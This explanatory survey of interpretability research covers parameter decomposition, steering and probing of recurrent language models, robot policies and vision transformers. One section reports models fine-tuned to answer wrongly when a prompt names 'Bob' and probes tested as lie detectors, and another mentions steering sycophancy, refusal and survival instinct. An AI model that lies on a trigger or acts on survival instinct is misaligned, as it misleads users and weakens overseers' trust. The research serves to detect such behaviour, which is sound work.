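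In the text "< u , v >", the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547 after "v". The circuit for this prediction contains 158 pieces. Removing one MLP piece alone from the full model lowered the probability to 0.158, removing a different one alone lowered it to 0.243, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. The model then gave higher probabilities to other closing symbols, so it still seemed to detect that something was open.

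The four attention layers, numbered from 0, work partly in series. Layer 1 carries information about the opening bracket to the position of "v", where it helps trigger a query in layer 2 that matches opening symbols. Removing the circuit's attention outputs in layer 2 cut the probability of ">" to 0.02 and raised that of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. This suggests layer 2 supplies much of the information about which kind of bracket to close.

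These circuits map influence, but no one can calculate the model's output from them alone, so they don't provide the kind of mechanistic estimate ARC asks for. The connection strengths also come from gradients, which have the same weakness here as in the first version of the method.

### Editing emoticons by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried to change the model's behaviour by editing one piece. They found six pieces in an MLP matrix that are active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on the same characters elsewhere. In one of these, they kept the input direction V and replaced the output direction U with one that favours the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". Like the kernel scaling in the Sokoban network, this edit required no further training.

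They measured side effects as the KL divergence from the original model, both in the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and across other text. For comparison, they trained low-rank corrections (LoRAs) to the same matrix, using examples of the desired behaviour and a penalty for side effects. A LoRA trained on 10 examples gave a better balance between success and side effects near emoticons, but a worse one across other text. LoRAs trained on 947 examples did better on both measures.

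The hand edit works, but ordinary training works better when there are enough examples. The comparison depends partly on the decomposition, because the researchers found the training examples by checking where the edited piece was needed. They also measured success only where that piece was active, so an emoticon it missed would not have counted as a failure. They describe the task as cherry-picked, since the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for emoticons. They had not tried to improve the edit by accounting for the layer between the edited piece and the output.

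### Decomposing only what some inputs use

Splitting the whole model is wasteful if an engineer cares about only a few behaviours. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) recover only the mechanisms that the model uses on chosen inputs.

Running the ordinary method on just those inputs would not be enough. Suppose we only care about the input (1, 1) to the matrix W above. The piece (4 0; 4 0) and A both produce the right output, (4, 4), so this input gives no reason to prefer A. But on (1, −1), A contributes nothing, while the other piece contributes (4, 4), so subtracting that piece from W would change the output from (2, −2) to (−2, −6).

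Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on the chosen inputs and general text at the same time. The pieces have to reproduce the output without the remainder on the chosen inputs, but on general text the remainder stays in place and handles everything else. The method penalises using pieces on both kinds of text, which discourages pieces such as (4 0; 4 0) that interfere with other inputs.

They tested this on the same 67-million-parameter model, targeting code in CSS, the language used to style web pages. The targeted decomposition took about 7% as much computation as the full one and found 1,638 pieces. A model made only of these pieces predicted CSS fairly well, with a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original. On every other language tested, including English, the divergence was at least 2. Many of the pieces are also used for other kinds of text, so deleting all of them would not remove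 CSS cleanly. Removing individual CSS-specific pieces made predictions on CSS worse and left predictions on other languages unchanged.

The most precise edits were in a larger transformer, with 12 layers and 85 million non-embedding parameters. Python programmers usually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and the model had learned both endings. The method found 248 pieces for these two lines. Removing the pieces specific to one ending erased that ending and barely changed the model's predictions on other text, with a divergence below 0.01. Removing pieces from a decomposition that didn't use general text had large side effects.

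The researchers then swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces, rescaling them to match. The model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including within ordinary code. On most other tokens the divergence stayed below 0.1. This is better evidence than erasure, because the pieces had been tested for removal during training but not for rewiring. The researchers chose the two pairs in advance and tried no others. Short memorised phrases are easy to edit, though, and the researchers expect other kinds of knowledge to be harder.

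Targeted decomposition gives less detail than full decomposition. In the smaller model, the same two lines used 77 pieces in the targeted decomposition but 1,708 in the full one. If two mechanisms always act together in the chosen text, the method can merge them into one piece. To separate them, an analyst has to choose examples in which they don't always act together.

Redundant mechanisms are a more serious problem for erasing knowledge. If either of two mechanisms can produce the right answer, the method may keep one and leave the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy model that could copy a number using either of two attention layers, and the decomposition missed many of the redundant pieces. In a preliminary test, the CSS decomposition also seemed to miss some. An engineer who deleted every piece the method found could therefore leave a backup mechanism in place.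 Full decompositions may have the same problem.

### What the method assumes and what it costs

Parameter decomposition works only if a network is modular, meaning that different inputs use different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues assume this, and the training penalty encourages it, so the figure of 205 pieces per position is weak evidence of modularity by itself. The prediction loss is better evidence. If every input depended on most of the weights, keeping only 2% of the pieces should make the model's predictions far worse, but the loss rises only from 2.72 to 2.94. That rise still reflects computation that the sparse description leaves out.

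The results also depend on the analyst's settings. The pieces no longer reproduce the model if the penalty on causal importance is too high, and each input uses too many pieces if it is too low. The researchers say this penalty and the two learning rates usually need the most tuning on a new model. Even with the same settings, different random seeds produce different pieces. The average cosine similarity between each piece's input direction and its best match in another run was 0.52, compared with 0.13 for untrained pieces and 1 for an exact match. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored between 0.61 and 0.81. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many decompositions may be equally faithful, in which case another analyst could reasonably arrive at a different but also useful description of the weights.

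The amount of compute required is a more immediate problem. The network that predicts causal importance has eight layers and, based on its stated dimensions, about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model under study. Larger models will probably need larger predictors, and deeper ones may need more adversarial steps. Targeted decomposition takes less compute for a narrow question but doesn't explain the whole model. Researchers can check the predictor's outputs by removing pieces, but nobody has worked out how the predictor computes them.

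The pieces are not complete mechanisms, because each belongs to one weight matrix and a mechanism may involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore group pieces that the model tends to need on the same inputs, using a setting α that controls how readily pieces merge. With about 10,000 pieces, two equally common ones merge at α = 6.6 if each is needed at least 50% of the time the other is. At α = 60, the threshold is 90%. They did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups, because most single pieces were readable. The grouping also misses pieces that work together at different positions in a text, as the query and key pieces in attention often do.

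None of the three papers reports applying the method to a recurrent policy. In principle, it could use separate masks at each time step, as it does at each position in a text. In the lamp memory, the recurrent weight would have high causal importance between the lamp and the junction and low importance elsewhere. Removing more than half of it in the corridor would bring the self-weight below 1, and the memory would fade. But a small error at one step can persist in the hidden state, and in a closed loop it also changes later observations. The training loss would therefore have to compare behaviour over many steps, adding to the method's already heavy computation. The Sokoban network would be a useful first test, since researchers could check the pieces against the channels they have already labelled.

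## Larger recurrent models and robot policies

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a transformer language model with 67 million parameters. Researchers have studied recurrent language models and robot policies with billions of parameters, mostly with methods that need less compute, such as probes and steering.

### A memory of fixed size

Each attention head in a transformer stores a key vector and a value vector for every earlier token. The head searches all of them for each new token, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent language model keeps a fixed-size state instead, so its total work grows only in proportion to the length. In the recurrent model RWKV-7, the state is one square matrix per head, which *Cross-attention for State-based model RWKV-7* (2025) describes as a compressed history.

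Mamba, one of the architectures in which Li and colleagues found limit cycles, is a state-space model. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, write its update as

s(t) = A(t)s(t−1) + B(t)x(t)

y(t) = C(t)s(t) + D(t)x(t)

Here x(t) is a layer's input at the current token, s(t) is the state and y(t) is the output. A(t) determines how much of the old state the layer keeps. A(t) depends on the input, so the model can keep some information and drop the rest.

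Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, studies a related design called Gated DeltaNet, which some Qwen3.5 models use. Its state is a matrix S:

S(t) = α(I − βkkᵀ)S(t−1) + βkvᵀ

The gate α controls forgetting, and β sets the strength of the new write. If both are 1 and the key k has length 1, the update replaces whatever the state held under k with the value v. A later query equal to k then returns v, provided nothing has overwritten it.

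A 128-by-128 recurrent state holds 16,384 numbers however long the text is. An attention head with keys and values of 128 numbers each stores that many after 64 tokens. The recurrent state also has room for only 128 perpendicular keys, so in a long text the stored values have to overlap.

### Steering vectors, lenses and probes

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) of the research group EleutherAI ran an early test of methods developed for transformers on these models. They began with steering vectors. They averaged a model's activations over answers that show a behaviour and subtracted the average over answers that don't. They then added a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model ran. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct.

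Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and by at most 0.20 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. At 7 billion parameters, RWKV-v5 responded less strongly but more consistently than Llama 2. Sycophancy and refusal barely changed in several of the models. The researchers reported the layer with the largest effect for each steering strength, so these figures are somewhat inflated.

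They also steered the recurrent state directly. Because the state persists, they could add a vector once, just before the reply. A vector computed from "Use French" minus "Write in English" made RWKV-v5 tell a story in French about a dog. Steering the state and the other activations together had less effect than the two separate effects combined, perhaps because changing the activations already changes the state.

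The tuned lens trains a linear map for each layer to predict the next token from that layer's activations. In Mamba models with 790 million to 2.8 billion parameters and in a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4, these predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

For the last test, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer questions truthfully when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and tested whether the probes could identify the true answer to hard Bob questions. The best probe had an average AUROC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On Mamba it scored 0.98 for sentiment but only 0.49 and 0.52 on two arithmetic tasks, so it would be unreliable as a general lie detector.

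Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't look for circuits. Their steering vectors shift behaviour, and their lenses and probes read information from the model. All three methods can work even if we don't know how the state evolves.

### Reading a concept without being able to use it

Wang and Reid built a linear map from each layer's recurrent state to words without labelled examples, by averaging the Jacobian from that state to the final layer over 1,000 texts. They gave a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model an unfinished sentence about what lies north of the US state that has the Space Needle, and the model correctly answered "Canada". At one layer, the map ranked "Seattle" first from the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt, although the prompt never names the city.

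The same method can read the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer at each token. In that stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 words while the model processed "its northern border", then returned at the end. In Mamba-2, the state revealed known intermediate concepts better than the residual stream did across six kinds of task. But the state doesn't hold everything in readable form, since "May" appeared only in the residual stream for a question about the month of the emerald birthstone.

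To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers tried to replace one concept with another. One method exchanges the amounts of the two concepts in an activation. If the target is already stronger than the source, the exchange weakens it. They therefore proposed another edit:

x′ = x + |x·a|(b − a)

The vectors a and b have length 1 and give the source and target directions. The absolute value means the edit always pushes from the source towards the target. When the task was only to name the edited concept, the target entered Mamba-2's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for the exchange. The two edits differ in size, which may explain some of the gain.

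The edit worked much less well when the model had to use the concept. When Einstein was replaced with Newton in a question about a first name, the right answer became "Isaac", but edited models often answered "Newton". In Mamba-3, editing the state alone produced the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials, and editing the residual stream as well reduced this to 0. The unedited Mamba models answered only 20 to 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, so some failures may be due to weak models. Even so, an edit can reliably change a model's output without changing the concept it reasons about.

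### Replacing one write to memory

Young tried to explain smaller pieces of the memory with a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs activations from a few entries in a learned dictionary. Here each entry is a rank-one matrix, the same shape as a Gated DeltaNet write, so it can replace one. Young replaced single writes in Qwen3.5-0.8B with the most active dictionary entry. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than when the write was simply deleted.

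Doing better than deletion is a weak test, though. At layer 9, the median KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.40 when the write was replaced with the dictionary entry, 1.09 when it was deleted and 2.02 when it was replaced with a random entry. The dictionary entry preserves part of the write's effect but is far from an exact substitute.

The study also gives a formula for how an added write vwᵀ changes the score of a later token:

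change ≈ G × (w·q) × (v·u)

G is the product of the forget gates since the write, q is the later query, and u is the token's output vector. For example, if every gate is 0.9, about 35% of the effect survives after ten steps. With no fitted parameters, the formula matched the measured changes for eight dictionary entries with a median R² of 0.98. When Young used it to choose new writes, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84.6% of 2,000 trials, but the predicted and actual sizes correlated at only 0.16.

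Larger edits could change the generated text. Young chose 300 target tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, then wrote the recommended direction into three successive positions at three times the usual strength. All 300 appeared in the continuations, compared with 100 without the edit. The pooled results imply that the targets in the other 900 trials, which included rare words, never appeared.

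This is closer to a mechanism than a steering vector is, because the formula describes how a write reaches the output. But the method didn't transfer well to other models. In Qwen3.5-4B, replacing a write beat deleting it only 48% of the time, although the autoencoder reconstructed that model's state more accurately. In a Mamba-2 model with 370 million parameters, replacement beat deletion 88% of the time, but the formula failed and the generation edit had no effect. Fewer than 1% of dictionary entries closely matched between training runs, so another analyst could not expect to find the same ones.

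*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) reports a similar problem with locating a "state sink", in which Mamba's gates respond disproportionately to tokens such as line breaks. In Mamba-1, the units that a probe selects carry the causal effect, but in Mamba-2 the effect can be localised to more than one set of units.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports better benchmark scores after steering selected subspaces in Mamba. Its modified model, Stable-Mamba, scored even higher, but the researchers didn't test its several changes separately, so it is unclear which changes mattered.

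### Dividing the work between attention and recurrence

Hybrid language models contain both attention and recurrent layers, so researchers can test whether the two kinds of layer do different jobs. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention from two sizes of RecurrentGemma and from Jamba-Mini-1.6, and accuracy at retrieving information from the text fell to 0%. Keeping only 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. They conclude that the two kinds of layer have completely separate functions, with retrieval depending only on attention.

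The ablation shows that attention is necessary, but it can't rule out a role for recurrence. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid with 20 attention heads and 492 state-space heads. Removing heads one at a time showed that 11 attention heads and 5 state-space heads were critical for retrieval. The designers had kept those 20 attention heads because they mattered for retrieval in the original transformer, so the concentration of retrieval in attention heads was mostly built in.

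*Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found a more specific role for recurrence, in which it works in series with attention. The recurrent state carries the search target and helps build the query that attention then uses to find it. Removing attention from such a model would reduce retrieval to zero, even though recurrence determines what to look for.

### Steering robots

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a model of images and text, then learns to imitate robot demonstrations. OpenVLA produces discrete action tokens, which software converts into movements. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) explains that π0 adds a network, the action expert, that generates continuous actions. These models are built on transformers, but they work in a closed loop.

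In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) looked for single neurons related to movement. Each neuron in a feedforward layer adds a fixed vector to the network's activations, in proportion to how active the neuron is. The researchers converted these vectors into scores for tokens and grouped neurons whose highest-scoring tokens had similar meanings, such as "slow" or "up". To steer the robot, they set every neuron in a group to the same chosen activation.

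In tests of the 7-billion-parameter OpenVLA on ten simulated LIBERO tasks, such as putting objects into containers, activating "fast" groups of neurons moved the end of the robot's arm 27.7% further on average than activating "slow" groups. The effect varied greatly with the number of neurons and the strength of the edit, and was close to zero in at least one setting. Activating "up" neurons in only the late layers worked almost as well as activating them in every layer, while activating them in only the early layers had little effect.

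The next tests used a real UR5 robot arm and π0-FAST, a 3-billion-parameter version of π0 that produces action tokens. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without labelling those differences.

| Intervention | Result compared with no intervention |
|---|---|
| "Low" | The arm carried a toy lower |
| "High" | Little difference |
| "Slow" | The model predicted smaller movements |
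| "Fast" | Little difference |

Random neurons had little effect, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering. But the speed test was open-loop. The robot executed only the unsteered actions while the researchers calculated the steered ones alongside, so errors from moving slowly could not build up. The measurements of height and displacement don't show whether a steered robot still completes its task. Häon and colleagues warn that one group could mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

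Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, edit only as much as necessary. They train a linear observer to read a quantity such as the robot's state or action from the activations, then keep its reading within a chosen range. If the observer reads w·x and the nearest limit is c, the smallest edit that reaches the limit is

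x′ = x + (c − w·x)w/|w|²

If w has length 1 and the upper limit is 1, the controller subtracts 0.5w when the reading is 1.5 and changes nothing when it is 0.8. The controller ran in closed loop on π0.5, both in LIBERO and on a real robot. The robot stayed within its constraints more often and kept its task performance, with about 1% more computation. These results are better evidence of useful control than displacement alone. They identify a direction that affects the action but don't explain how the model chooses the action.

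Reading a quantity from a model's internal state can also help locate a fault. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), probes could decode with over 99% accuracy whether the model had linked the instruction to the scene. The paper concludes that the fault lies later, in the pathway that produces actions. That is plausible, but a probe may read information in a form that the action pathway can't use.

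Good reconstruction does not guarantee good behaviour either. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five VLAs in which averaging activations across token positions destroyed information needed for action, despite a high reconstruction score.

### Treating depth as time

A vision transformer (ViT) divides an image into patches, represents each as a token, and adds a "cls" token that summarises the image. The tokens pass through a series of layers with different weights, so the network isn't recurrent. But if several neighbouring layers do almost the same thing, we could describe them as one block applied repeatedly.

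In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared each token's activations across layers. The layers fell into a few consecutive phases, and activations were similar within each phase. An algorithm chose the boundaries between phases. For each phase, the researchers trained one block to replace all its layers. The resulting network, which they call Raptor, runs for as many steps as the original and is trained to reproduce the activations at every layer.

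They applied this to DINOv2 ViT-B, a widely used vision model with 12 layers. They then froze each network and trained linear probes on its output for three tasks:

| Network | Distinct blocks | ImageNet-1k accuracy | Segmentation score (higher is better) | Distance error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor | 2 | 81.2% | 39.6 | 0.648 |
| Raptor | 3 | 83.0% | 43.0 | 0.618 |
| Raptor | 4 | 83.2% | 43.6 | 0.607 |
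| DINOv2 ViT-S | 12 | 80.9% | 44.6 | 0.600 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 12 | 84.5% | 47.5 | 0.578 |

The surrogate recovers 96% of ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-1k with two blocks and 98% with three. It is weaker on tasks that need detail at every location. With two blocks, it keeps only 83% of ViT-B's segmentation score, and even with four it does worse than the smaller ViT-S.

The gap between open-loop and closed-loop training seen in controllers also appears in Raptor. When each block learned to predict the next layer from the original network's activations, the three-block version reached only 3.9% accuracy. Training the model on its own outputs as well raised accuracy to 72.7%, because the model learned to cope with its earlier errors.

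If we treat depth as time, each layer is one step of a dynamical system. The activations keep growing in length, so they don't settle at an ordinary fixed point, and Jacobs and colleagues studied their directions instead. Activations for images of the same class moved towards similar final directions, and small disturbances tended to fade. The cls token turned sharply near the end, while the patch tokens increasingly moved together. By the final phase, the updates occupied only about six dimensions.

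These results suggest attractors, but some of the evidence would look similar without them. The researchers measured how closely each layer's direction matches the direction at the last layer, and that match is 1 at the end by definition. Growing activations can also hide a disturbance that stays the same size. A sideways change of 1 turns a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but a vector of length 50 by only about 1 degree. Running the final block for extra steps would test more directly whether the directions have settled.

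The surrogate and the dynamics also come from networks of different sizes. According to a later summary, *Discovering Implicit Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers* (Jacobs, Hakim and colleagues, 2026), the dynamical analysis used the much larger ViT-G.

### What matching activations leaves unproved

A surrogate can reproduce every activation on the tested inputs without using the original mechanism. Suppose a two-layer network doubles its input and then adds 2. Given the input 1, its states are 1, 2 and 4, and a surrogate that doubles twice produces the same states. Given the input 3, the original produces 3, 6 and 8, but the surrogate produces 3, 6 and 12. Testing on many images makes such a coincidence less likely, but different mechanisms could still agree on ordinary images.

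Raptor's blocks also receive the number of the layer they are imitating, so they can behave differently at each step. In smaller experiments, untrained ViTs were easier to reconstruct than trained ones, so a good fit doesn't show that training created a reusable algorithm.

The best evidence for the phases comes from swapping layers in DINOv2 itself. Replacing a layer with another from the same phase preserved accuracy, while replacing it with one from a different phase made the model collapse. This supports treating the phases as functional groups, though it doesn't explain what each group computes. Raptor predicts the activations that ordinary images produce, but using it to plan edits would require it to predict the effects of those edits too. One could test whether it does by making the same change to an intermediate activation in both networks and comparing their later layers.
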